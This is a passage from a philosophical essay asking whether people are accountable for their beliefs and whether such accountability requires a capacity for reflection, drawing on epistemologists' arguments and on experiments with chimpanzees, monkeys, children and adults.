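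This is a good argument, because it would be hard to hold people responsible for what they do on purpose if they were not responsible for their purposes. McHugh then says that people have the control needed to be responsible for a belief only if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons in two ways. Across a suitable range of circumstances, they must be able to recognise the reasons they have (or at least take an intelligible view of them), and must believe accordingly. People with paranoid delusions fail to recognise reasons against their delusions, because they explain away any objection. People with repressed beliefs, or prejudices that they sincerely disown, may recognise the reasons, but their beliefs do not change.

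McHugh's condition gives plausible verdicts on both Alston's student of Locke and the lazy student Toribio imagines in his place, because only the lazy one could have followed the professor's reasons. But it applies more widely than Toribio's condition. Perceptual beliefs can satisfy it, because people sometimes refuse to believe that things are as they look. So the person who fell on the steps may be responsible for believing there were three, though not at fault.

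The condition's implications for animals are less clear. McHugh says that dogs can be loyal but no moral norm requires them to be, because such norms cannot guide them. But the dog under the tree would presumably leave if it saw the squirrel running across the lawn. Anyone who wants to exclude the dog has to explain why this does not count as recognising a reason.

Pamela Hieronymi has a different explanation of why choice does not matter. To believe that the last train leaves at 11.40 is to have settled, for oneself, the question of whether it does. Other people can then ask what settled it, and this makes the believer answerable. This also explains why Alston's $500,000,000 is no use. The money bears on whether it would be good to have the belief, not on whether the United States is a colony, so it cannot settle that question. On this account, the failure Alston noticed follows from what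 beliefs are and does not show that people are passive in relation to them.

Hieronymi calls the control involved in settling a question *evaluative*, and contrasts it with *manipulative* control. Li (2026), in *Belief, Agency, and the Spontaneity of Consciousness*, illustrates the difference with a woman who wants to believe that her child is safe. She can exercise manipulative control by making a phone call to get convincing evidence, but she does not become convinced at will. Li objects that a special kind of agency for beliefs looks ad hoc unless someone explains why responding to reasons is agency at all. This objection need not trouble a naturalist. If people are accountable because they can respond to reasons, it matters less whether to call the response agency, although which reasons are good is still a normative question.

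Hieronymi's view fits Joe especially well, because he already had the evidence he needed and his mistake was to settle the question against it. Joe's case is harder for Rik Peels to explain, since he thinks indirect influence over beliefs is enough for responsibility. For Peels, a person believes responsibly if they had control over factors that influenced the belief and either violated no intellectual obligation in coming to hold it or had an excuse. He argues that responding to reasons would not make people responsible if they could do nothing to gather evidence or improve their intellectual habits. This account works for the passenger, who should have looked at the departure board, but there was nothing more that Joe needed to look up.

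Rettler's version of the influence view can account for Joe's case. It holds that people are to blame for a belief only if they could carry out an intention to reflect, where reflecting would improve their beliefs, and Joe could have stopped to think. But a defender of McHugh's view could dispute that blame for a belief requires the ability to reflect.

Some recent philosophers have tried to show that beliefs are freer than Alston thought. *Doxastic Responsibility and the Challenge of Doxastic Voluntarism*, published in 2025, argues that people are responsible for beliefs because they can deceive themselves and can also monitor and control their own thinking. This fits wishful thinkers, who could have believed otherwise by being more honest with themselves, but it fits the lazy student less well, since he had no obvious motive for preferring his reading of Locke. Li appeals instead to Jean-Paul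 Sartre's idea that consciousness is spontaneous, which means it determines itself towards certain ends before any reflection or act of will. On this view, beliefs can be active without being voluntary. But Li thinks this is true of all beliefs, so it does not explain why people should answer for some of them and not for others.

Naturalists still need to explain accountability despite Alston's argument, because the example of intentions is good evidence that people can be accountable for states they do not choose. If Peels is right, much of what they need to explain is accountability for how people inquire, which a theory of content could reasonably leave to other theories. But if McHugh or Hieronymi is right, people are accountable for the beliefs themselves.

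### What it is to hold someone to account

Luvisotto, in *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs*, argues that philosophers have concentrated on only one way of being responsible for a belief. She adopts Gary Watson's distinction between *accountability* and *attributability*. Holding people accountable means demanding that they comply with norms that apply to everyone in a community. Such a demand is fair only if they can comply, which is why control matters. Something is attributable to a person if it shows what they value. Watson's example is a friend who betrays her ideals by choosing a dull, secure job over a riskier, more enriching one. One might think her cowardly, but she owes nobody an apology, and her choice is "nobody's business".

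Luvisotto thinks that people judge beliefs in this way too. Someone who readily believes the worst of strangers might seem mean-spirited, whether or not anyone is entitled to demand that they think differently. Such criticism could still be apt even if Alston were right about control. But telling someone "you should have checked" makes a demand, and so does criticizing the lazy student. A naturalistic theory that explained only how beliefs reveal a person's values would not explain these demands.

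Rettler describes blame as a demand that the believer acknowledge the reasons they ignored. Buckley (2025), in *On the Relevance of Self-Disclosure for Epistemic Responsibility*, proposes that we can hold someone to account for a belief by changing how we trust them, without necessarily blaming them. We might stop taking the person's word on a subject, or become less willing to look into it with them. Judging that they have believed badly is not enough, because we could do that and still trust them as before.

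Buckley compares two men who deny that human activity is changing the climate. Sam has plenty of evidence that it is, and would feel compelled to change his mind if he considered that evidence more carefully. Doug often researches the subject at the library and reasons flawlessly from what he finds, but his community's leaders have cut off outside evidence. Buckley thinks it is appropriate to trust both men less about the climate and that doing so holds them both to account, although Doug is not to blame.

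Doug is in much the same position as the members of Alston's isolated community. On Toribio's account, they are blameless on one reading of "could" and blameworthy on another. Under Buckley's proposal, they can be held to account without settling whether they are to blame. But people also stop relying on a faulty thermometer, and nobody holds a thermometer to account. Buckley replies that Doug's rational capacities are intact, so trusting him less is unlike discounting an instrument or the words of someone talking in their sleep.

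This reply is reasonable, but it means that a change in trust does not by itself count as holding someone to account. A dog might learn to ignore a person who only pretends to throw the ball, and its behaviour might look much like a loss of trust. A naturalist could much more easily explain why people rely less on poor sources than why they can properly ask Doug, but not the thermometer, for reasons. For Buckley, the difference lies in Doug's capacities as a believer, and the marks of a good believer include a willingness to reflect on one's beliefs and justify them.

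## Whether accountability requires reflection

Toribio's first premise is that accountability requires a capacity for reflective evaluation. Joe the logician has this capacity and the dog under the tree presumably lacks it. But "accountability requires reflection" can mean several things, and a good argument for one of them may do nothing for the others. A responsible believer might need:

- *constant reflection*, which means actually examining every belief;
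- *the capacity to reflect*, which means being able to examine a belief when there is reason to;
- *responsiveness to reasons*, which means forming and giving up beliefs as the evidence changes, with or without the ability to think about the evidence as evidence.

If accountability requires constant reflection, the passenger with the old timetable has to ask whether it is any good before she believes it. If accountability requires only the capacity to reflect, she must be able to ask this when something prompts the question, such as last year's date on the cover. If responsiveness is enough, she need only change her mind when she sees the train pulling out at 11.15, and the dog can do about as well when it sees the squirrel running across the lawn.

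Toribio holds that accountability requires the capacity for reflection and "critical pop-out", the skill of noticing when to use that capacity. Her premise is wrong if accountability requires less than this, and incomplete if it requires more.

### Norman the clairvoyant

The best-known argument for constant reflection comes from Laurence BonJour. He imagines Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. Norman has no evidence for or against the possibility of clairvoyance or his having it. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York City. He has no evidence about this either, but the belief is true and his clairvoyance produced it.

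A reliabilist seems bound to approve of Norman's belief, since it comes from a process that produces true beliefs. BonJour calls the belief "epistemically irrational and irresponsible". He argues that believers have a duty to reflect critically on their beliefs, and that if Norman had done so, he would have seen that he knew of no reliable way he could have found out where the President was. In *Reflection On*, Smithies takes BonJour to assume that a belief is justified only if the person holds it on the basis of reflection.

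Even if BonJour is right about Norman, the case cannot show that people are *accountable* only for beliefs they have examined. Norman has not examined his belief, and if that meant he wasn't accountable for it, BonJour could not criticise him for holding it. Anyone could then escape criticism by never reflecting. Constant reflection could at most be a duty that accountable people have.

They probably don't have even this duty. Alston proposed that a justified belief is one that *could* survive critical reflection, even if no one has reflected on it. On this view, Norman's belief is unjustified because reflection would show him that he has nothing to support it. This explains what is wrong with the belief without requiring anyone to examine all their beliefs.

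Smithies develops Alston's proposal by supposing that the reflecting is done by an idealised version of the believer, who has the same evidence but unlimited powers of reflection. A dog's belief might pass this test even though the dog cannot reflect. But "ideal" here means ideally rational or justified, and Smithies acknowledges that the account therefore presupposes normative facts. A naturalist could not use it to explain where such facts come from.

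### Kornblith's regress

Hilary Kornblith, who argues in *On Reflection* (2012) that philosophers have greatly overrated reflection, makes two objections to BonJour. One is that people form most of their beliefs without reflecting, so on BonJour's view they know very little. The other is that the duty to reflect is impossible to fulfil.

Suppose the passenger does examine her belief about the train. She concludes that the timetable is a reliable source and that her belief is therefore well supported. This conclusion is a *second-order belief*, a belief about another belief. If an unexamined belief is irresponsible, so is this one until she examines it. Examining it produces a third-order belief, which she must also examine. Wherever she stops, she will be relying on a belief she has not examined.

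In *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980), BonJour described the central structural problem for a theory of knowledge as avoiding an infinite regress in which each belief depends on another for its justification. The externalist theories he discussed try to stop this regress with beliefs whose justification does not depend on that of other beliefs. If Kornblith is right, demanding reflection instead brings back a regress.

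Critical pop-out explains how reflection can start without an earlier act of reflection, but it does not solve Kornblith's problem of how reflection could ever finish.

Smithies argues that requiring only the capacity to reflect does not solve the problem, because even the most reflective people can manage only so many steps and so lack the capacity to examine their beliefs at every level. This is a good objection to the view that a belief is justified only if the believer could complete the whole series. But accountability may require much less. The passenger may only need to be able to examine whichever belief she has reason to examine, and she will usually stop having reasons to continue long before she reaches the limit of her ability.

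### Williams's default entitlement

The philosopher Michael Williams takes a middle position that depends on distinguishing three senses of "responsible". *Accountability* means that others may properly hold a person to standards and ask them to answer for what they do. *Due diligence* means that the person has taken proper care. *Liability* means that they have to put things right when something goes wrong.

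Someone can be accountable for a failure despite having exercised due diligence. If a company inspects every brake it makes and one fails anyway, a court may still make the company pay. Lawyers call this *strict* liability because it does not depend on carelessness.

Williams holds that believers are strictly liable for error, meaning that they have to withdraw a belief that turns out to be wrong, however careful they were. A passenger who relied on the railway's own departure board was not careless, but once she sees that the train has gone, she cannot defend her belief about the departure time by saying she was careful. If she told a friend the time, she ought to correct that too.

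Williams denies that due diligence requires people to examine their beliefs in advance. They have a *default entitlement* to a belief, which lapses only if a proper query arises and they cannot answer it. A query is proper only if there is some reason behind it. For example, a passenger relying on a timetable has to answer someone who says "That timetable is last year's", but not someone who asks "How do you know that timetables aren't all wrong?", unless that person has some reason to suspect that they are.

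This escapes Kornblith's regress because the regress depends on the assumption that an unexamined belief is irresponsible, and Williams rejects that assumption at every level. The passenger has a default entitlement to her belief about the train. If a friend asks whether the timetable is current, she might answer that she picked it up at the station this morning, and she has a default entitlement to that belief too. The friend needs a new reason to query it and cannot just repeat "And how do you know that?" Proper queries could in principle continue for a long time, but the passenger does not have to answer them all before she is entitled to believe anything.

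Norman is an awkward case for this position because he seems to be entitled to his belief about the President if nobody questions him. Williams could reply that any ordinary adult knows that people don't find out where a president is without seeing or hearing something, so a proper query arises as soon as Norman has the belief. This is plausible for an ordinary adult, but BonJour stipulates that Norman has no evidence against clairvoyance. The more literally one takes this stipulation, the less there is to prompt a query, and the less obvious it is that Norman has been irresponsible.

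Williams's distinctions help with Alston's isolated community, whose members get their false beliefs from tradition. Toribio leaves it open whether they are to blame. On Williams's view they are accountable, since they can give and consider reasons. They may have exercised due diligence, if nothing in their surroundings raised a proper query, but they are still liable for their errors and would have to give up their beliefs if a visitor showed that those beliefs were false. People who disagree about the community may be asking about different kinds of responsibility. Some disagreement will remain over whether the members should have noticed a query that nobody raised.

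Williams's position supports the capacity requirement. To answer the remark about last year's timetable, the passenger must be able to see that the remark bears on whether she should rely on the timetable. Kornblith has replied that all this describes knowers rather than knowledge. His reply does not affect premise 1, because accountability is a status of believers.

### Whether reflection provides control

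People can reflect on their beliefs and change them, and other animals apparently cannot. *Reflection and Responsibility* (Hieronymi 2013) argues that the control reflection gives people does not explain why they are responsible for their beliefs.

Being able to think about something does not by itself give a person control over it. Kant imagined a creature that could contemplate its own happy state while instinct governed everything it did. To control their beliefs by reflecting, people would also have to be able to change those beliefs to fit their view of what they should believe. But deciding how something should be and then making it so is acting intentionally. Reflective control would therefore be another intentional action, one that people perform on themselves, and citing it does not help explain why people are responsible for what they do.

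Hieronymi accepts that people are responsible for some things because they can affect those things and others rightly expect them to do so. She calls this *jurisdictional* responsibility. For example, an owner is responsible in this way for a dog's misbehaviour or a car's worn brakes. But jurisdictional responsibility presupposes that the owner is already responsible for actions such as training the dog, so it cannot be the basic kind. The basic kind comes from settling a question for oneself.

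A person can be responsible for the same belief in both ways. Suppose a member of a prize committee is not supposed to know who the candidates are, but stays in a conversation and comes to believe that candidate four is Jones. The other members can ask for evidence that it is Jones, because the member has settled the question of whether it is. They can also complain that the member should have left the room, and the member cannot answer that complaint by citing evidence about Jones, however good it is.

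A defender of reflection might accept all this but still hold that people are responsible only if they *could* have reflected and done better. Hieronymi replies with the case of a man whose self-esteem depends on pride in being male. Everyone around him shares this attitude, and nobody has ever questioned his. He could not have done better simply by paying attention and trying harder, but he can still show disrespect for a woman, and she can resent it. Moral demands, like hymns written for a typical congregation, are not adjusted for people who are less able to meet them.

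Hieronymi adds that the demands of a hymn don't apply to people who cannot sing at all. If the same is true of the demand to justify one's beliefs, then to be accountable people don't need to be good at reflecting, or able to reflect successfully on the particular occasion, but they do need to be able to take part.

Hieronymi's view also leaves more room for premise 1 than its main argument suggests. She grants that nobody can be negligent in managing their beliefs unless they can think about them, and "You should have checked" is a charge of negligence. She also grants that a person who could not think about reasons could not understand a request for them. She claims only that some reactions that go with responsibility, a wider notion than accountability for beliefs, would still apply to such a person. For example, a creature that had a view of what was true and important but could not think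 about its own mind might still be cruel.

People who can reflect resent one another but not their cats. Hieronymi suggests this is because showing someone respect or disrespect requires recognising that they can rightly have expectations of you. That requires thinking about another mind, and a creature that can think about other minds can presumably think about its own. Reflection would then accompany responsibility without being what gives people control. She presents this idea as preliminary, and would welcome the result that relations with pets are continuous with those between people.

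Smithies argues more directly for the capacity requirement. To resent or blame people is to demand that they meet certain standards. Such a demand is pointless if the creature it is made of cannot understand the standards and use that understanding to regulate its beliefs. So dogs, though they can have justified beliefs, cannot be responsible for them. Hieronymi denies that resentment is a way of addressing anyone, since people can sensibly resent the dead. She may be right about resentment, but asking someone to justify a belief is plainly a way of addressing them. Smithies's argument is therefore stronger for accountability than for responsibility in general.

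People don't always answer "Why do you believe that?" by giving reasons. J. L. Austin contrasted inferring from various signs that a pig is nearby with having the pig in plain view. Roessler, in *Perceptual knowledge and the ‘activity’ of belief*, argues that someone who has the pig in plain view can answer the question by saying "I can just see it." This explains how they know, and nobody who knows something can be wrong to believe it. Roessler therefore objects to Hieronymi's definition of answerability as being open to a request for one's reasons.

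Reflection is still needed despite this objection, because "I can just see it" is a claim about the speaker's own relation to the pig, and the speaker must be able to withdraw it on learning that the light was bad. But the objection suggests that people can answer for many perceptual beliefs they never inferred from anything. Toribio classifies most perceptual beliefs as mindless, so if Roessler is right, accountability may extend further than she thinks.

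### Undercutting evidence

Two kinds of evidence could give the passenger reason to doubt her belief about the train. If she sees it leave at 11.15, she has *rebutting* evidence, which counts against what she believes. If she notices that the timetable is last year's, she has *undercutting* evidence, which shows that her grounds are unreliable without suggesting that the train leaves at some other time.

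Undercutting evidence looks like the best chance of showing that responding to reasons already involves reflection. Hofmann, in *Rational belief, reflection, and undercutting defeat*, constructs an argument for this in order to reject it. Without a premise that the conclusion does not need, it runs:

1. A creature that responds to reasons must be able to give up a belief because of undercutting evidence.
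2. To do so, it must have the concept of belief.
3. So a creature that responds to reasons must have the concept of belief.

A creature without the concept of belief cannot think that one of its beliefs is badly supported, so it cannot reflect in Hofmann's sense. If the argument were sound, any creature responsive to reasons would have at least part of what reflection requires.

To see the appeal of the second premise, imagine a child who has learnt to rely on a thermometer that shows only whether something is safe or too hot to touch. A parent tells the child to ignore the thermometer when a red light is on. The parent means that the child should not use it then to form beliefs about temperature. A child without the concept of belief might instead take the light to mean that the display is wrong. If the display then showed "safe", the child would conclude that the object was too hot, when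 the child should instead check in some other way.

Hofmann nevertheless thinks the second premise is probably false as a claim about what is strictly possible. A creature could simply have a disposition to stop relying on the thermometer whenever the light came on. But it is difficult to see how an ordinary child could *acquire* this disposition, through teaching or trial and error, without understanding what a belief is.

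Hofmann mainly objects to the first premise. Acting rationally requires beliefs formed for good reasons, but not the ability to respond to undercutting evidence. Creatures without that ability still give up beliefs. Someone who hears the doorbell and believes that a person is at the door *now* will stop believing it as time passes, and if they open the door and see nobody, they have rebutting evidence. Hofmann concludes that small children and some animals can respond to reasons without reflecting, and that people acquire reflection later. Whether they do so is a question for experiments.

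This is a persuasive account of rationality, but it makes the capacity to reflect look more important for accountability. When people say "You should have checked", they are often pointing to undercutting evidence that the believer had or could easily have found, such as the date on the timetable. In Alston's story of the job candidate, he failed to ask whether his colleague Broom was a good judge. A believer who could respond only to rebutting evidence would not see why the date or Broom's judgment mattered, so it would be unfair to expect them to check.

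Joe's mistake is different because what he already knew showed directly that his belief was false. A creature with no concept of belief might overlook rebutting evidence in much the same way. If Joe is accountable and the creature is not, it must be because Joe can understand the question "Why do you think so?" and can see where his answer goes wrong.

Hofmann leaves open whether responsibility requires reflection. He suggests in a note that if responsibility consists in the ability to do otherwise, a creature might have that ability through rational capacities that involve no reflection. But the dog could also have done otherwise in this sense, because it could have looked up at the tree again. That ability is not enough to make "You should have looked again" a fair criticism of the dog.

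The imaginary creature with the red-light disposition is a better test. It responds correctly even to undercutting evidence, but it could not understand being asked why it had stopped using the thermometer, so it is not accountable on the definition used so far. A critic may object that this follows from the definition alone. In a sense it does, but the definition describes the practice naturalists have to explain, in which people ask Joe, but not the dog, for reasons. Someone who preferred a definition based on responsiveness would still have to explain that practice under another name.

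### Reflecting with other people

Reflection can involve other people, as when the friend in the timetable example raised the query. Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, argues that Kornblith's criticisms of reflection overlook this. Kornblith cites psychological research suggesting that people who examine their own beliefs often end up congratulating themselves. Ambardekar grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that it concerns *individual* reflection, not *social* reflection, in which people who disagree work out together what there is good reason to believe.

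People are much better at finding faults in other people's arguments than in their own. Ambardekar cites a 2016 experiment by Trouche and colleagues, who tried to trick participants into thinking that their own arguments were someone else's. More than half of those who fell for the trick rejected the arguments, and they were more likely to reject invalid arguments than valid ones.

Groups can do very well on problems with a definite answer. For example, if five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, how long would 100 machines take to make 100? The correct answer is five minutes, but most people answer 100. According to figures Ambardekar takes from the journalist David McRaney, 83 percent of people working alone got at least one of three such questions wrong and about a third got all three wrong, while nobody in groups of three or more got any wrong.

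Ambardekar argues that groups sometimes reach the right answer when each member has only part of it, so social reflection does more than spread answers that one member found first. But on religion, politics and morality, people who hear opposing arguments sometimes hold their own views more firmly afterward. Ambardekar claims only that Kornblith has not shown social reflection to be unreliable, not that it is reliable overall.

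For premise 1, reliability matters less than what each participant must be able to do. People who live among critics need less skill at noticing when their own beliefs should be re-examined, because others will often notice for them. Requiring every believer to have the skill of critical pop-out therefore seems to demand more than accountability does. But each participant must still understand an objection as an objection. If they couldn't, critics could change their minds only in the way one trains a dog, which Toribio rightly distinguishes from learning through reasons.

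Ambardekar also uses a broader definition of reflection than Hofmann does, one that includes asking whether one thing is a good reason to believe another, without any thought about one's own beliefs. Kornblith's example is a juror who stops to consider whether the evidence supports a guilty verdict. This capacity would be enough to answer many requests for justification, since a question like "What shows that he did it?" is not about anyone's beliefs. Hofmann doubts that anyone could have it without the concept of belief, because a reason is always a reason *for* something, and here it is a reason for believing. If he is right, the broader definition does not lower the requirement by much.

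People can reflect in this way without knowing why they came to hold a belief. Ambardekar imagines a detective who suspects the butler, then re-examines the evidence and discovers that the butler's employer planted some of it. The detective can correct his belief even if he does not know what really made him suspect the butler. But if someone asks why he first suspected the butler, he may be unable to give a true answer. People can therefore be better at answering for what they believe now than at explaining how they came to believe it.

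### The premise that survives

The defensible version of premise 1 is that people are accountable for a belief only if they can consider a proper query about it, whoever raises it, and defend or revise the belief in response. They need not have examined the belief already. Being able to change one's mind in response to contrary evidence is not enough, because dogs can do that and are not accountable for their beliefs.

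Retreating to this version weakens the rest of Toribio's argument. If people were accountable only for beliefs they had examined, those beliefs would share a distinctive history and could plausibly be treated as a distinct kind of state. But this version appeals to a capacity to take up queries, which belongs to the person and covers many beliefs the person never examines. Toribio could still say that people are more disposed to question some beliefs than others, but that is a difference of degree. Premise 1 therefore gives little support to her claim that mindful beliefs are a distinct kind.

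Even a full explanation of this capacity would leave the word "proper" unexplained. The passenger ought to answer a friend who says that the timetable is last year's, but may ignore a stranger who asks how she knows that not all timetables are wrong. She can reflect equally well on both challenges, so her capacity for reflection cannot explain the difference.

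## Experiments on reflection in animals, children and adults

Toribio's contrast between Joe and the dog assumes that adult humans can evaluate their own beliefs and that other animals cannot. Psychologists have tested both assumptions. An animal cannot say why it changed its mind, so researchers have to look for behaviour that only a creature able to evaluate its beliefs would produce.

### Chimpanzees and undercut evidence

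The best evidence that some animals can do this comes from a study of chimpanzees that Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. They tested 15 to 23 animals in each of five experiments at a sanctuary in Uganda, according to Nautilus. The researchers hid food in one of several boxes, gave a chimpanzee a clue and let it choose. Then they gave it another clue and let it choose again.

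In the first two experiments, the clues pointed to different boxes, and one clue was stronger than the other. Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence* describes a strong clue, a window through which the chimpanzee could see the food, and a weak one, the noise of something moving when a researcher shook the box. A conference abstract, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), gives results for 15 chimpanzees. They were more likely to switch boxes when the weak clue came first than when the strong one did, and in both experiments a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. An animal that just followed the latest clue would have switched equally often in either order. But an animal that always preferred food it had seen to food it had heard would also have passed the test with the window, without thinking about its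 evidence.

The next two experiments, which 404 Media also covered, made such simple rules less plausible. In one, the researchers took away the box with the strongest clue, and the chimpanzees had to choose between a box with a weaker clue and one with none. In the other, a new clue either repeated what the chimpanzees already knew or added to it. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* reports that, overall, the animals almost always chose the box that a model of rational choice predicted.

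The last experiment matters most here because it used undercutting evidence. The abstract gives results for 22 chimpanzees. In one version, a chimpanzee chose a box after seeing food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or a clear screen. In the other version, the chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled, and the experimenter then showed it either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. The chimpanzees switched to the other box more often after the picture or the stone than after the clear screen or the leaf. Again, chance would produce such a difference less than one time in a thousand, and there was no sign that the effect differed between sight and sound.

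Neither the stone nor the picture was a clue about the other box. Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that changing one's mind when a reason is defeated is evidence of being aware of why one holds a belief. Engelmann told Scientific American that the behaviour is very hard to explain "without appealing to some notion of reflection".

The chimpanzee may, however, have been thinking about the box and not about its belief. Something in the box made a noise, the stone would explain the noise, and so there is no longer any sign of food in that box. Every step in this reasoning is about noises, stones and boxes. The picture would similarly explain the apple shape the chimpanzee saw. The leaf rules out the cruder explanation that chimpanzees abandon any box found to contain something inedible, but it doesn't rule out this one.

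A harder test would undercut a clue without revealing what had caused it, as the red light does in Hofmann's thermometer example. Until chimpanzees pass such a test, the experiment shows that they can work out when a clue is no longer good evidence. This is more than the dog under the tree has to do when it sees the squirrel on the lawn, but it does not show that chimpanzees have second-order beliefs.

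### Monkeys that decline a test

Other researchers have looked for *metacognition*, or thinking about one's own thinking, by letting animals decline tests they might fail. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed monkeys five images in a row and then tested whether they could pick out which of two had appeared first. The monkeys could decline any test. They made more mistakes, and declined more often, when the two images had appeared close together in the series. The monkeys had to remember how close together the images had appeared, so one possible interpretation is that they inspected their memories and found them poor.

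Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, think that this kind of conclusion is too quick. One mental process can control another without being about it. Attention controls perception, but nobody supposes that paying attention to a noise involves thinking about hearing. They suggest that a monkey facing a hard choice imagines making each response and expects neither to succeed. A wrong answer usually means a boring wait before the next trial, so declining looks better. The monkey is uncertain and acts on its uncertainty, but it need not think "I am uncertain". This explanation extends easily to the order test, where a poor memory would give the monkey only a weak expectation about either image.

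One experiment supports the risk explanation. Capuchin monkeys at first seemed unable to use the option to decline a trial, and some researchers concluded that they lacked metacognition. Carruthers had suggested that they might just care less about risk. The original task had two possible answers, so a guess would be right half the time. When Beran and colleagues offered six possible answers, which cut the chance of guessing correctly to below 20 percent, the capuchins began to decline the hard trials.

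Carruthers and Williams also worked with Nicholson and colleagues on a study of people, published in 2019. Autistic and non-autistic adults did a version of the monkeys' task and also reported how confident they were in their answers. If both tasks drew on the same ability to monitor one's own mind, performance on the two should have been correlated, but the correlation was close to zero in both groups. The autistic adults did as well as the others on the monkeys' task but worse on the confidence reports. Carruthers and Williams acknowledge that there could be two separate kinds of metacognition, only one of which the monkeys have, but they see little reason to think so.

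Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, are more inclined to credit monkeys with metacognition. They review experiments in which apes and macaques had to accept or decline a test before seeing it, or bet on their answer after giving it. In those experiments, an animal could not decline merely because no answer attracted it. They also describe monkeys with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, whose judgments about how well they would do no longer matched what they remembered or perceived. This is a problem for Carruthers and Williams if a weak memory alone is enough to make a monkey decline. They could reply that the damage had disrupted a further process of appraising risk.

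Chimpanzees behave much like the macaques. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) let chimpanzees choose between two cups and then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The chimpanzees took the certain reward more often when they had not seen where the food went. Here too, the animals might be responding to a low chance of getting the food without thinking about their own ignorance. Subias and colleagues cite the psychologist Josef Perner's point that behaviour seldom distinguishes being in a state from *knowing* that one is in it.

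Proust (2019) disputes that metacognition has to involve thoughts about thoughts, and defends a simpler kind that works through feelings such as uncertainty or confidence. If monkeys have such feelings, they may have something like critical pop-out, Toribio's trigger for taking a second look, though they might still have nothing like the critical assessment that is supposed to follow. This would help a naturalist, because one part of what Toribio requires would then be widespread among primates and fairly well understood.

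### When children start to evaluate reasons

Children struggle to explain why they believe something until they are about five or six, according to research summarised in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* (Melis and Blakey, 2025). A younger child who looks for a toy in a box and finds the box empty will stop believing that the toy is there, but may not understand the question "Why do you think it isn't there?"

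Some of the relevant abilities appear earlier. O'Madagain and colleagues let children and chimpanzees choose between two boxes containing rewards of different sizes, then turned the boxes to show the rewards through lenses that made them look larger or smaller. When the new view conflicted with their first choice, five-year-olds and chimpanzees peeked in from the top before choosing again, but three-year-olds did not. But the conflicting view was rebutting evidence, so participants could notice the conflict without asking whether the first view had been a good one.

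*Nonverbal Rationality?* (Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Schleihauf and colleagues came closer to testing that with four- and five-year-olds. The children formed a belief for a reason and then heard a "meta-reason", a reason about that reason. They were more likely to change their minds if the meta-reason suggested that their original reason was bad, and more likely to keep the belief if it supported that reason. Some may have been deferring to the speaker. But if they were responding to the meta-reasons themselves, children can use undercutting evidence put to them in words about a year before they can reliably state their own reasons.

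Melis and Blakey argue that children could reach this stage without first learning to think about thoughts. When a child follows someone's directions and keeps finding nothing, each failure rebuts a belief. The child might conclude from these failures that the person is unreliable, which would undercut whatever that person indicates next. On their view, this conclusion is already a basic kind of reflection, because the child has to treat something as evidence and judge it likely to mislead.

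Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues tested this idea with 36 two-year-olds, 39 dogs and 21 pigs. Each watched two people indicate where a reward was, one of whom was always right and the other only half the time. The two people first crouched behind a screen, later lifted something above it and finally made a sound. Changing the action helped show what a subject had learnt. A subject that had merely learnt to distrust one person's crouching would have to start again with lifting, while one that had concluded that the *person* was unreliable would be wary straight away.

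None of the three groups distinguished between the two people. When they later had to choose between them in new tasks, they chose the reliable one 49.78 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. All three groups tended to follow both people less as the experiment went on, the children most of all. Blakey and colleagues suggest that the participants may have concluded that both people were unreliable, or simply become unsure what to do. The experiment gives no good evidence of reflection in any of the groups.

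### Adults who fail the test or misreport their reasons

The results from two-year-olds, dogs and pigs do not show that they cannot recognise an unreliable source. In *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*, Blakey, Melis and colleagues (2025) gave a tablet version of the same task to 120 adults, nearly all of them presumably able to explain what an unreliable source is. Half received weak feedback, in which a wrong choice produced no reward. The other half received strong feedback, in which a black X marked each wrong choice and the reward then appeared in the other place.

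| Feedback | Told the two people apart | Kept following both | Neither pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (60 adults) | 20 | 28 | 12 |
| Weak (60 adults) | 5 | 47 | 8 |

With weak feedback, which was closer to what the children and animals had received, only five of 60 adults clearly came to treat the two people differently. The others had the capacity to do so, but distrusting the unreliable person brought no extra rewards, because following someone who is right half the time in a choice between two places works as well as guessing. In the strong-feedback group, participants who had kept following both people tended to choose the reliable one when the two were later set against each other, so some had apparently noticed who was unreliable without acting on it. Failing this task is therefore weak evidence that a creature, whether pig or student, cannot reflect.

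Another worry is that adults are often wrong about their own reasons, as one would expect if Kornblith's doubts about reflection were justified. Carruthers and Williams cite a 1977 review by Nisbett and Wilson, who argued that people are poor at identifying which of their thoughts and feelings caused them to act. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated what they called *choice blindness*. They asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, and then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and some justified their supposed choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

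These participants gave reasons for a choice they had not made, so those reasons cannot have led them to it. Carruthers thinks people make errors like this because they know their own minds by applying to themselves the skills they use to interpret others, and can therefore misread themselves as they misread other people. He and Williams point out that human metacognition is usually not very accurate, develops late, varies between cultures and seems to depend partly on teaching.

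The choice-blindness experiment weakens the idea that people can look inward and identify the causes of their beliefs, but accountability does not require them to do so. Like the detective who suspected the butler, people can correct a belief without knowing what first led them to it. The experiment did not test whether they can make such corrections. It also concerned taste in faces, where there is little to be right or wrong about and nobody would ordinarily say "You should have checked."

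An experiment would be more troubling for Toribio if people gave a reason for a belief, accepted that the reason was bad and went on believing as firmly as before. If this usually happened, the reasons people gave when challenged would have little to do with what they believed, and the lazy student's promise to reread Locke would count for little.

### Whether people distinguish kinds of belief

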